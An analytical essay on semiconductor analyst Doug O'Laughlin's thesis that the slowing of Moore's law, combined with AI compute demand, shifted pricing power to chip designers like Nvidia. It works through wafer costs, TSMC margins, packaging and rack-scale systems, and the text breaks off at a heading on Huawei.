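# Doug O'Laughlin on the economics of compute scaling and the slowing of Moore's law

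## Who is Doug O'Laughlin, and what did he conclude from the slowing of Moore's law?

Doug O'Laughlin is a semiconductor analyst who founded the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge and is president of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research to investors and the chip industry. For decades computing got cheaper because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistor, the tiny switch that chips are made of. Since 2020 O'Laughlin has argued that this source of cheaper computing was running out just as AI developers found a use for almost any amount of it. Most of his writing on AI traces where money goes as a result.

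O'Laughlin became interested in chips as an investor. In 2018 he was looking for high-quality companies to hold for years, and he found ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. He recalled in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code for Finance + The Global Memory Shortage* (2026), that he fell in love with the company, started reading textbooks and went on to study the rest of the industry. He wrote under pseudonyms at first. In *@FoolAllTheTime*, the investor Alex Barrow introduced him to podcast listeners only as "Mule", a generalist investment analyst with a passion for semiconductors. By November 2024 he was representing SemiAnalysis, alongside his colleague Dylan Patel, in an interview with Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business.

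O'Laughlin said in ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge* that he tries to begin a new research project with whatever is relevant now, but he almost always gains a deeper understanding when he turns to the history, because the first chips had few enough transistors for a person to follow. He also said that he writes almost everything from a financial perspective, and his claim about Moore's law is about prices and profits. Most of that claim would hold even if an engineer showed that transistors will keep shrinking for another decade.

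### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and AI scaling laws

In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, plotted how many components fitted on a chip and extended the line. Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) points out that Moore's four yearly data points, beginning in 1962, implied a doubling every year. In 1975 Moore revised the doubling period to two years. The same essay argues that the law held for so long because many independent companies coordinated their work around it. If so, it can also end for commercial reasons, well before transistors reach their physical size limit.

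People use the name for two different claims. One is about number: the count of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The other is about cost: each transistor also gets cheaper. What connects them is the way chip factories charge. A factory sells by the wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes many chips at once, so

cost per transistor = price of a wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it.

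If a new generation of manufacturing doubles the number of transistors on a wafer and the wafer's price stays the same, the cost of each transistor halves. If the wafer's price also doubles, Moore's law still holds for the number of transistors, but each one costs as much as before.

O'Laughlin means the second. When he calls the law dead, he is not denying that chipmakers still fit more transistors onto each new generation of chips. In early 2022 the industry site SemiWiki republished a series of his essays, including *Semiconductor Packaging History and Primer* (2022) and *The Rising Tide of Semiconductor Cost*. *The Rising Tide of Semiconductor Cost* opens by describing Moore's law as a promise that exponential progress will make things cheaper and better, and warns that the industry's old rules are starting to break down.

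Dennard scaling is a separate rule from Moore's law, and it failed earlier. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. A transistor's switching power is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for each volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor *k*, capacitance falls by *k*, the square of the voltage falls by *k*², and the transistor can switch *k* times as often, so its power falls by *k*². Its area also falls by *k*², so a chip of the same size holds *k*² times as many transistors and runs *k* times as fast without getting hotter.

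In the mid-2000s, chip designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor needs a certain voltage to turn off properly, and as designers approached that limit, current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. With the voltage stuck, faster chips ran hotter, so clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second and manufacturers used their extra transistors to add processor cores. More cores help only when a program can split its work into pieces that run side by side, which ordinary office software mostly can't do. Computer graphics work splits easily, which is why graphics processing units (GPUs), Nvidia's specialty, have thousands of small cores. Neural networks also suit these chips because nearly all their work is multiplying large grids of numbers.

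The demand for computing depends on scaling laws, which are measured regularities by which AI models improve predictably as developers give them more computing, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to The New Yorker, many researchers had expected language models beyond a certain size to start memorizing their training material, until a 2020 OpenAI paper showed improvement continuing along a power law. In that paper, a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as *C*^−0.05, where *C* now stands for the computing used in training, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11 percent. The magazine compares the curve to a hockey stick, which gets the economics backwards, because each further 11 percent cut costs about ten times as much as the one before it.

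OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, in the middle of that year. In *GPT 3*, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that it was 116 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and thought it was different in kind because it could learn many tasks from a few examples or an instruction. Branwen's *scaling hypothesis* describes the idea that this progress would continue as deeply unpopular, even after the GPT-3 results had drawn some public notice.

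### The 2020 thesis

O'Laughlin was among those who took the results seriously. In 2020, as an early pitch for Fabricated Knowledge, he published a post whose title he remembers as roughly "GPT-3 and the Writing on the Wall", and which he calls his favorite of everything he has written. What follows is his retelling of it to Latent Space in February 2026, when Nvidia had already become the world's most valuable company. Hindsight may have tidied it. The argument runs:

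1. Scaling laws give AI developers a reason to buy far more computing, so demand climbs steeply.
2. The end of Moore's law slows the growth of supply.
3. Anyone who can still make a better chip gains pricing power.
4. The computing that AI needs is parallel, so makers of parallel processors gain most.
5. Nvidia is pretty much the only company that will benefit.

The segment list for the podcast with Barrow gives some outside support for the dating. It includes "Moore's Law is Dead", a comparison of processor types for AI, "NVIDIA and ARM", Google's AI chip, and Intel as a possible "value trap" (a stock that is cheap for good reason). Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020 and gave up in February 2022, so the recording probably falls in or near that period, before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. The list fits the retelling fairly well, but it doesn't show how firmly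 O'Laughlin singled out Nvidia.

The original part of O'Laughlin's argument is the step from the slowing of Moore's law to pricing power. As he remembers it, investors in the 2010s thought of semiconductors as a mature, consolidated business and preferred software. That made sense while Moore's law was healthy. Every two years or so, factories offered all their customers a cheaper and better transistor, so a designer with a mediocre product could recover much of the lost ground by moving to the next generation, and buyers could wait for better chips. Once those improvements stop, better performance has to come from engineering that rivals can't order from a factory. Nvidia buys its manufacturing from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which also serves Nvidia's competitors, so any lasting advantage has to come from something other than the transistors. O'Laughlin attributes it to Nvidia's command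 of every part of the system, from the chip to the networking between chips.

*Defying Moore*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, reports that specialized chips made on an older 12-nanometer process can outperform general 7- and 5-nanometer chips on deep-learning tasks. This supports the third step of O'Laughlin's argument but weakens the fifth, because if specialized chips can win with old, cheap manufacturing, Nvidia should face many challengers. O'Laughlin anticipated some of them. According to *Lessons from Doug O'Laughlin*, a digest of his writing, he also argued in 2020 that the big technology platforms were moving into custom processors, such as Google's AI chip, to control what they paid for computing. That is hard to reconcile with only Nvidia gaining, unless its control of the whole system matters more than any one good chip. O'Laughlin's premises support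 the conclusion that good designers will earn more, but singling out one company required a further judgment about Nvidia.

### Could demand alone explain Nvidia's rise?

The judgment was good. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8 percent.

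O'Laughlin told Latent Space that the scale of this still shocks him, and that he would not have believed it at the time even though he had written the thesis. When the interviewer remarked that it had been one of many theses, he agreed and said he was happy with his long-term record. An analyst who publishes many theses will sometimes be spectacularly right, so one success is weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound than that the conclusion was correct.

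Other people reached a similar forecast without relying on the slowing of Moore's law. In July 2020 the machine learning researcher Andy Jones wrote in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. He based this on what GPT-3 could do and what rich companies could afford.

Jones's figures also allow a rough test of how much the slowdown could have mattered. *Are we in an AI overhang?* cites a doubling time of 3.5 months for the computing used for leading AI systems, with most of the growth due to rising investment. At that rate, computing doubles about seven times in two years. Moore's law at its full pace would halve the cost of a transistor over the same period, which would pay for one of those seven doublings. The other six would still have required more money or some other source of efficiency.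 If demand grew at only half that rate, Moore's law would pay for one doubling in three or four. In either case, spending on chips was going to surge, and the end of Moore's law made the surge somewhat bigger.

The supply of computing also may not have slowed, if supply means what a buyer gets from one chip. According to the hardware site TechPowerUp, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in a talk that a single GPU's performance at running AI models had improved a thousandfold over ten years. That is a doubling every year, the pace Moore first saw in 1965, before he revised it to every two years in 1975. The figure is Nvidia's own, and it covers the task for which Nvidia was redesigning its chips. But Dally's explanation is close to O'Laughlin's: engineers once relied on ever smaller and faster transistors, and now they have to invent something new for each processor. The second step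 of the thesis should therefore say that the improvement every chip designer received from the factories slowed, even though the improvement Nvidia could sell did not.

With that change, the thesis is mainly about who keeps the money, which can be checked against Nvidia's margin. In the same quarter of 2020, Nvidia had revenue of $4.73 billion and a gross margin of 62.6 percent. Each dollar it spent on making products brought in about $2.67 in sales, compared with $3.97 by the autumn of 2026. The markup had grown by about half and the cost of what Nvidia shipped had grown more than sixteenfold, which multiply to the 24-fold rise in revenue. This comparison is crude, because games were still Nvidia's largest business in 2020 and because the costs reflect more expensive components as well as more of them. Still, most of the growth came from volume, as we would expect if demand drove it.

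The markup was already high in 2020, as one would expect if pricing power came before the boom. This could support O'Laughlin, but Jones gives a different reason for the markup. *Are we in an AI overhang?* says that Nvidia's "monopolistic cloud contracts" raised the cost of computing about tenfold. That is also pricing power, but it comes from a dominant seller's terms of sale, which such a seller could impose whether or not transistors were getting cheaper.

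The memory business makes the cause of high margins even harder to identify. Micron sells memory chips that buyers can get in nearly the same form from Samsung or SK Hynix, and few investors ever credited it with an engineering lead like Nvidia's. Yet *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* (Sean, 2026) reported that Micron had booked $54.23 billion at a gross margin of 87 percent, well above Nvidia's, while the head of Intel complained that memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold. The episode summary from Latent Space attributes the memory shortage partly to a lack of factory investment during the previous downturn. None of that requires the end of Moore's law. Micron's results also make "pretty much the only one" look too narrow, and the notes to the podcast with Barrow even promise "a better play than Micron".

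Over time, it should become easier to tell whether high margins come from a shortage or an engineering lead. Margins that rest on scarcity fall when new factories open, while those that rest on being the only company able to build the better system should outlast the shortage. Sean expects Micron's first new plant in Idaho to start its first wafers around mid-2027. Nvidia has not yet had to sell AI systems when chips were plentiful, so the strength of its margins under those conditions is untested.

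## Why does he say leading-edge transistors stopped getting cheaper?

O'Laughlin published *The Rising Tide of Semiconductor Cost* on November 22, 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. He thought the rise in chip prices would last, and connected it with the breakdown of Moore's law. The subtitle, "It Isn't Transistory", puns on "transitory", the word central bankers were using that year for inflation they expected to pass. The more obvious explanation for rising chip prices was the pandemic. Factories couldn't keep up with orders, so they charged more, and on this explanation prices would fall once supply recovered.

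Prices were rising even for very old technology. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Price Hikes to Result in Higher Retail Pricing* cited an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that a wafer made with a 90nm process, which dates from the early 2000s, would cost 38 percent more in 2022 than in 2020. In February 2022, Intel bid for Tower Semiconductor, which runs older factories. O'Laughlin recalled that he had written the previous November that these factories were in a very strong position, and he regretted leaving Tower out.

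Owners of old factories benefit when new processes stop making transistors cheaper. As long as each new process offered cheaper transistors, customers kept moving to it, and the owners of older factories had little power to raise prices. If the new process is no cheaper, many customers stay with the old one. Eben Upton, the founder of the computer maker Raspberry Pi, told Tom's Hardware in 2019 that 28nm had the lowest cost per transistor and would probably remain the cheapest for the foreseeable future.

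The higher prices then fall on buyers who have no alternative. Twelve days before O'Laughlin's essay, Fortune (2021) reported that the German chipmaker Infineon expected to pay foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) hundreds of millions of euros more, and planned to pass a similar amount on to carmakers. In Fortune's view, the carmakers would have to accept this while the shortage lasted, so the shortage could explain the episode as well as O'Laughlin's argument does. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Production Costs for Most Auto Chipmakers in 2025* (2025) found production costs still rising that year, long after the shortage had ended, which favors O'Laughlin's explanation, although general inflation had also raised costs.

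### Working out the cost of a transistor

Cost was part of Moore's law from the start. In *RIP Gordon Moore*, an obituary for ChinaTalk, O'Laughlin quotes in full Moore's 1965 sentence about "the complexity for minimum component costs". EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, gives the passage around it. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but with too many, more chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 within five years, by which time each component would cost a tenth as much.

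The same considerations determine how many working transistors a wafer holds, so the formula for their cost can be written out in more detail:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (transistors per unit area × usable area × yield).

Usable area leaves out the rim of the wafer, where whole chips don't fit. Yield is the share of chips that work.

Suppose a $20,000 wafer has 60,000 square millimeters of usable area, with 200 million transistors per square millimeter, and 80 percent of the chips work. That makes 9.6 trillion working transistors, at $2.08 per billion. Now suppose the next process costs $30,000 a wafer and is 1.15 times as dense. If yield stays at 80 percent, a billion transistors cost $2.72, about 30 percent more. Density would have to rise 50 percent, as the wafer price did, to keep the cost per transistor the same. New processes also tend to start with lower yields. At a 65 percent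 yield, a billion transistors would cost $3.34.

TSMC doesn't publish a price list, but these prices are close to those reported in the trade press. AleksandarK's *TSMC 3 nm Wafer Pricing to Reach $20,000* cites estimates for three generations from the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, and Design & Reuse, an industry site, gave $30,000 or more for 2nm.

| Process node | Reported price of a wafer | Density gain needed to break even |
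|---|---|---|
| 7nm | $10,000 | |
| 5nm | $16,000 | 1.6 times |
| 3nm | $20,000 | 1.25 times |
| 2nm | $30,000 | 1.5 times |

For logic circuits, the part of a chip that calculates, TSMC advertised density gains above the break-even figure at both 5nm and 3nm, so logic transistors still got slightly cheaper on these estimates. That changes at 2nm, which TSMC describes as at least 1.15 times as dense as its 3nm process for a chip with a typical mix of circuits. With a gain of 1.15 times, a 2nm wafer would have to cost less than $23,000 for its transistors to be cheaper than those on a $20,000 3nm wafer.

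The rise in cost per transistor is more certain than the 30 percent figure. TechSpot reported that TSMC would raise prices for its most advanced nodes by an average of 3 or 4 percent from January 2026, and perhaps by 10 percent for some. If a 3nm wafer now costs $22,000, moving to 2nm makes each transistor about 19 percent more expensive. Reports of past prices also disagree. Live in the Future, a little-known website, puts the price of a 3nm wafer at 80 percent above the 2018 price of a 7nm wafer, while the DigiTimes estimates put it at double.

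### Why wafers cost more and hold fewer extra transistors

Wafer costs have always risen. According to New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies*, the cost of a wafer of a given size rose about 12 percent per generation during the 1980s and 1990s. Density nearly doubled each time, so a transistor still became roughly 40 percent cheaper. Since then, each generation has raised wafer costs by much more and density by less.

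Much of the added cost comes from printing finer patterns. A factory builds a chip in layers, and for each layer it coats the wafer, projects a pattern onto it with light and etches the pattern into the material. When the lines became too fine for a single exposure, manufacturers had to split one layer's pattern across two or more, each with its own coating and etching. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer lines in one exposure, but a single machine costs well over $100 million. At 2nm, TSMC also changed the transistor so that the gate that switches it wraps all the way around the channel that carries the current, and this takes more steps to make. Fortune (2026) lists additional steps and costlier materials among the reasons for higher chip prices. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* forecasts that chipmakers will spend $125 billion to $145 billion on factory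 equipment in a year, and attributes this more to the tools each new node needs than to the number of new factories.

Density has improved less than expected largely because memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. Processors store the data they use most often in these cells, on the chip. A cell took up as much room in TSMC's mainstream 3nm process as in its 5nm one. If half of a chip's area consists of circuits that don't shrink, doubling the density of the other half reduces the chip to three-quarters of its former size, so overall density rises by a factor of 1.33 instead of 2.

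Factories also cost more. EmbeddedRelated compares TSMC's $19.45 billion 3nm plant in Tainan with plants that cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, an increase of 13.7 percent a year. Most of that money goes on equipment, whose cost companies spread over only four or five years, so a new plant has to earn the money back quickly.

The formula leaves out the cost of designing the chip, because the customer pays for that separately. The design cost matters most to companies that sell few chips. A $500 million design adds $10 to each chip if the company sells 50 million and $500 if it sells a million.

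### Did the decline end at 28nm?

The best independent evidence suggests that transistors stopped getting cheaper well before O'Laughlin started writing. In 2013, McKinsey's *Moore's law* warned that cost per transistor could stop falling below 28nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Zvi Or-Bach, the head of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, presented an analysis in 2014 that found it had already stopped falling. His company sells a way of stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them, so he had a commercial interest in this result. Milind Shah of Google, which buys huge numbers of chips, later reached the same conclusion. Shah tracked the cost of 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that each carry out one logical operation. That cost once fell by about 30% with each generation. It stayed flat after TSMC began mass production at 28nm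 in 2012, and is now slightly higher than it was then.

The date makes sense technically because, soon after 28nm, manufacturers had to start using several exposures for one layer and then replace flat transistors with ones that stand up from the silicon like fins. In *RIP Gordon Moore*, O'Laughlin also equates the death of Moore's law with the end of "planar shrink", the shrinking of flat transistors, and with the failure of Dennard scaling.

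Shah's result is hard to reconcile with Design & Reuse, which calls 2nm the first major transition at which cost per transistor will rise. It is also hard to reconcile with the wafer prices above, which imply that logic still got a little cheaper at 5nm and 3nm. The difference probably comes from what each analyst counts, since a whole chip includes memory that hardly shrank. All of them agree that the old decline of about 30 percent per generation is over. O'Laughlin's essay therefore came after that decline had ended but before costs had clearly risen.

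Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, defended Moore's law for decades, which makes his view especially useful here. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) declared the law dead as a claim about cost, because the cost per unit of wafer area now rises faster than density. Elsewhere he describes a test Moore proposed in the 1990s, under which the law would fail if the cost of a given area rose by more than 30 percent. With density doubling, a 30 percent rise would still make each transistor 35 percent cheaper, so Moore's test required transistor costs to fall rapidly. A step from $20,000 to $30,000, a 50 percent rise, fails even a much weaker test.

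One of Hutcheson's calculations in *Moore's Law broken?* doesn't show that transistors became more expensive in real terms. He compares inflation of 4 percent a year, or 8.2 percent over two years, with a density gain of 7 percent, and finds that cost per transistor rises by about 1 percent. But if prices across the economy rise by 8.2 percent, the transistor has become cheaper relative to everything else. Hutcheson's case for a real increase depends on the growing complexity of manufacturing, which he says this calculation leaves out.

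### How much of the price is TSMC's profit?

The prices in the table are what customers pay, including TSMC's profit. People often confuse these prices with TSMC's production costs. For example, the TechPowerUp article that passed on the DigiTimes figures describes $10,000 as what TSMC spent to produce a 7nm wafer.

The price of a transistor could have risen much more than the cost of making it. Live in the Future gives TSMC's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 as 67.7 percent, a record for the company. Suppose TSMC had earned 60 percent on a $20,000 wafer and now earns 67.7 percent on a $30,000 one. Its manufacturing cost per wafer would have risen from $8,000 to about $9,700, or 21 percent. With a density gain of 1.15 times, each transistor would cost only 5 percent more to make, and most of the 30 percent increase in its price would be extra profit. Profit's share of the increase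 is probably smaller than this, because 67.7 percent is an average for the whole company. The 2nm process brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue that quarter, and new processes usually have below-average margins at first.

TSMC's explanations for its price rises also have little to do with smaller transistors. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, cited inflation, according to Windows Central. PC Gamer's *TSMC admits it's 'jealous' of memory chipmakers' margins* attributes an increase of up to 10 percent expected in 2027 to materials and to factories abroad. Wccftech published figures from SemiAnalysis, O'Laughlin's firm, in which higher labor costs and depreciation per wafer account for most of the extra cost of TSMC's American plants. A company that builds in Arizona to satisfy the US government would pay those costs even if transistors had stopped shrinking.

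But some of the margin pays for the next generation. EmbeddedRelated explains that profits from the previous two generations typically finance a new factory. TechInsights' *TSMC's 60% Margin Quest* argues that TSMC needs a margin of about 60 percent to survive at the leading edge. On that view, only the part above 60 percent is a reward for scarcity or weak competition. Weak competition is also partly a result of rising costs. Conversable Economist (2025) describes how the expense of leading-edge manufacturing drove out companies that weren't specialists.

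This objection seriously weakens the idea that physics and engineering explain the whole increase. It barely weakens O'Laughlin's point about prices, since Nvidia pays for TSMC's margin as well as its costs. But it matters for forecasts, because a strong competitor could bring the margin down, though that competitor would face much the same manufacturing costs.

Prices might also fall simply because a process gets older. In the SemiWiki forum thread *Do wafer costs decline as a node matures?*, Tanj recalls Intel arguing that new processes carry a premium, and that once it fades, each process fits a price trend that is still downward. Recent prices give this argument little support. TechSpot describes four straight years of price increases for 2nm wafers, and even 90nm wafers became more expensive during the shortage.

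### Earlier false alarms

People have predicted for decades that expensive factories would end Moore's law, and Moore himself worried about it in 1995. Hutcheson says in *Design Costs too high?* that the complaints began in the 1970s, when a factory cost nearly $10 million, less than many single machines cost today. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes the Intel engineer Mark Bohr's joke that the end of the law is always ten years away.

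The mistake was to look at the price of the factory without dividing it by output. In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, Hutcheson (2010) took the example of a Toshiba plant that cost $8.5 billion and could process 240,000 wafers a month. That works out to $3.5 billion for 100,000 wafers a month, the usual size of a large memory plant, and companies had been paying that much for ten years. He wrote that depreciation per wafer had been flat for twenty years. The growth in factory prices from $1.5 billion to $19.45 billion is therefore weak evidence for O'Laughlin's claim unless someone also shows that output per dollar has fallen.

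Hutcheson now thinks it has. In TechInsights' *Inflation*, he recalls predicting about a decade earlier that manufacturing costs would rise significantly in the early 2020s if the industry failed to move to 450mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of today's 300mm ones. The industry gave up on the larger wafers. In *The R&D Crisis redux*, Hutcheson (2025) says that chipmakers escaped an earlier surge in research costs by collaborating and merging, but that too few companies remain at the leading edge for much more merging. The false alarms are a good reason to distrust arguments based on factory prices, but they don't undermine a comparison of wafer cost with density, which already takes output into account.

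### When a more expensive transistor is worth buying

A transistor that costs more may also be faster or use less power, and buyers may be willing to pay for that. Even Raspberry Pi, whose founder had praised 28nm for its low cost, later moved to a smaller process for its fifth model. Hutcheson bases a new Moore's law on this willingness to pay, in which manufacturers shrink transistors to make chips more valuable instead of cheaper. Creative Strategies argues that AI gave the industry this new reason to keep shrinking transistors, and that without AI the leading edge would have hit a much harder limit.

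Sellers of AI chips can easily absorb higher wafer prices. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest chips, so even if every one works, the silicon in each costs $333 at $20,000 a wafer and $500 at $30,000. The extra $167 hardly matters for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but it would wipe out the profit on a cheap phone.

The objection limits how much O'Laughlin's claim about cost explains, without refuting it. If silicon is such a small part of an AI chip's price, more expensive transistors can account for very little of the price of AI computing.

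## Where do performance gains come from if transistors no longer get cheaper?

In his 2024 essay *The Data Center Is the New Compute Unit*, O'Laughlin argued that engineers can keep improving computers by moving the parts closer together. Smaller transistors had helped partly because signals had less far to travel, which saves time and energy, and he argued that the same holds for chips in a package, packages in a rack and racks in a building. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot service, has an English text of the essay on a page titled *数据中心新Moore定律* that doesn't name the author, but FiberMall, a networking vendor, attributes the same argument to O'Laughlin. According to *Lessons from Doug O'Laughlin*, he expects improvements in the chip to expose new limits in packaging, in the links between chips, and in power and cooling.

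### Packaging

A lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimeters of a wafer at a time. This area, the reticle limit, caps the size of a single chip. O'Laughlin's colleague Dylan Patel noted in *Advanced Packaging Part 1* (2021) that Nvidia's data center chips had been close to the limit for more than five years.

Patel also described a bottleneck in moving data on and off the chip. Transistor density had kept up with Moore's law, but the data transfer rate had doubled only every four years. Over twenty years, density at that pace grows 1,024-fold, while the transfer rate grows 32-fold. A chip connects to its package through a grid of tiny metal bumps, traditionally up to 200 microns apart. Spacing them 130 microns apart instead fits (200/130)², or about 2.4 times, as many into the same area, and spacing them 50 microns apart fits 16 times as many.

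TSMC reaches that spacing with a method called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It places several chips side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors, and then mounts the assembly on an ordinary package base. This lets Nvidia join two maximum-size chips into one processor and surround them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. HBM is fast because each stack sends data over very many wires at once, and only a package this dense has room for them.

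Interposers are expensive, but manufacturers keep using them because cheaper alternatives produce too many faulty packages, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future Of Packaging Gets Blurry*. Some of those faults occur because the materials expand by different amounts when heated, which warps the package. A failed package can also waste the good chips inside it.

### Interconnect and the rack

The largest AI models need more memory than one package holds. A model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes little arithmetic, but the processor has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache (a stored record of the preceding text) from memory. Operators keep processors busy by answering many requests at once, and the caches for all those requests have to fit in HBM. GPUs that can quickly use each other's memory can serve more requests together, which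 lowers the cost of each token.

O'Laughlin's rule for linking chips is to use the cheapest connection as far as it will reach. HBM comes first, inside the package, then copper cables within the rack, and optical fiber only after that. The Register's *Nvidia embraces optical scale-up as copper reaches limits* reports that copper is cheap and reliable and uses no power of its own. But it works only over short distances. Fiber reaches farther but needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electricity and light, and transceivers cost money, draw power and can fail.

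In 2022 Nvidia announced a system that relied heavily on fiber to link 256 GPUs, but later dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Doug O'Laughlin's profile on the SemiAnalysis website lists him as a co-author.

The rule also depends on prices. The essay on Kimi used the rule to declare the death of CXL, a technology for sharing memory between machines. But in February 2026, O'Laughlin told Latent Space that a memory shortage had revived CXL as a way to reuse old memory chips.

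Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which first shipped in 2024, followed the copper approach. It links 72 GPUs in one rack, up from eight in most earlier systems, so closely that software can treat them as a single processor. The rack draws 120 kilowatts and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, relies on liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. O'Laughlin thought liquid cooling made the approach possible. His essay cites an estimate by the computer engineer Andy Bechtolsheim that a liquid-cooled rack could handle more than 300 kilowatts, and equates that with at least one generation of smaller transistors.

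Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 Unveils Revolutionary Chips, Systems, and Optical Networking* (2025) describes a planned Nvidia rack that would use up to 600 kilowatts, five times as much as the NVL72, and hold four times as many processor chips. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, explains that designers accept such power use because each kilowatt produces more tokens when more GPUs fit within reach of copper cables.

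Packing a rack this tightly made it harder to get working. O'Laughlin told Latent Space that the GB200 arrived late and was unstable. Nvidia is not the only company with this idea. In August 2025, AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia organized a tutorial, *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), at the chip-design conference Hot Chips.

### The data center as one computer

Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* calls the data center the new unit of computing, much as O'Laughlin did. At this scale, the main limits are electricity and the network between racks. Nvidia addresses the network limit with co-packaged optics, which move the conversion of electrical signals to light next to the switch chip. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, another article O'Laughlin co-wrote, estimate that this could cut the power use of a very large cluster by up to 12 percent, partly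 by removing a layer of switches.

Other savings come from managing the building's power. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, estimates that in the best case operators could fit 30 percent more of them into the same power budget by planning for the power racks typically draw instead of their maximum. It also estimates that cooling with warmer water, at 45°C, could make room for 10 percent more racks at best.

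NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes a planned OpenAI site with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and about 1.5 million GPUs, which would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment. That works out to $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including its share of the networking and other equipment. A very large chip contains only about $500 of silicon, even at 2nm prices, so nearly all the money goes to the other layers and Nvidia's profit.

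### How much of Nvidia's improvement comes from new transistors?

The step from Nvidia's Hopper generation to Blackwell is the best test, because TSMC makes both with versions of the same process. Nvidia cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark in which a Blackwell rack delivered 50 times the performance per watt of the Hopper-generation H200, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia had a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison. But even if the typical gain were a tenth as large, tokens would be 3.5 times cheaper, with almost none of the gain coming from smaller transistors.

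The next generation, Rubin, does use a new 3nm process. Patel and colleagues expected a Rubin package to perform 50 quadrillion four-bit calculations a second, against 15 quadrillion for the last Blackwell model, the B300. They attribute the gain to four changes:

- The 3nm process packs in more logic, although on-chip memory hardly shrinks.
- Moving the input and output circuits onto separate chips frees perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the main chips' area.
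- Each package draws more power, an estimated 1,800 watts.
- The circuits that multiply grids of numbers are probably larger and more efficient.

If the extra area raises performance in proportion, it accounts for a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 out of a total of 3.3. The new process, higher power and redesigned circuits together account for the remaining factor of about 2.7, and the article doesn't separate their contributions.

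Adding silicon to a package makes it faster without necessarily making computing cheaper. Rubin Ultra, the model planned to follow Rubin, would have four large processor chips instead of two and exactly twice the computing throughput. It would also benefit from keeping more data inside the package.

Some performance gains come from lower-precision arithmetic. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so it needs smaller circuits and less memory than a 16-bit number, and AI models can often tolerate the rounding. Nvidia gave the B300 50 percent more four-bit throughput partly by removing circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. This reduced the chip's performance for scientists whose physical simulations need those circuits.

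The effect of linking more GPUs is harder to isolate. Nvidia reported that the NVL72 ran models 15 times as fast as the H200, and Patel and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger group of linked GPUs. Both systems ran at eight-bit precision, so four-bit arithmetic can't be the cause. But the NVL72's Blackwell chips are also individually faster, so linking can't explain the whole gain.

Software can improve performance without new hardware. Nvidia's Dynamo program distributes requests among GPUs and saves the KV cache of a conversation to disk, so the GPUs don't have to recalculate it when the user returns. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar method and found what it needed in its disk cache 56.3 percent of the time. Dynamo also speeds up older Hopper machines.

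Nvidia's ways of quoting performance, which the article calls "Jensen math" after chief executive Jensen Huang, make these gains harder to measure. The company's headline computing speeds assume that software can skip half the numbers in a calculation, which the article says nobody does in practice. This assumption turns 989 trillion operations a second into 1,979 trillion. Nvidia also adds traffic in both directions when it quotes the speed of a link, so 900 gigabytes a second each way becomes 1.8 terabytes. In 2025 it began counting each processor chip inside a package as a GPU, so a rack with 72 packages became the "NVL144".

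Nvidia later reversed the last change. In its 2026 announcements, Nvidia again calls the Rubin rack with 72 packages NVL72, and it uses "NVL144" for a different rack with 144 packages. "NVL576" now means eight racks with 576 packages in total, but a year earlier it meant one rack with 144 packages.

Huang's headline figures also combine gains from better hardware with gains from using more of it. According to the article, he said Blackwell offers up to 68 times Hopper's performance and cuts costs by 87 percent. If the 87 percent refers to the cost of a given amount of computing, each dollar buys 7.7 times as much. The rest of the 68-fold gain would come from a system costing almost nine times as much, about what one would expect from comparing 72 linked GPUs with eight.

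### Huawei's substitute for better chips

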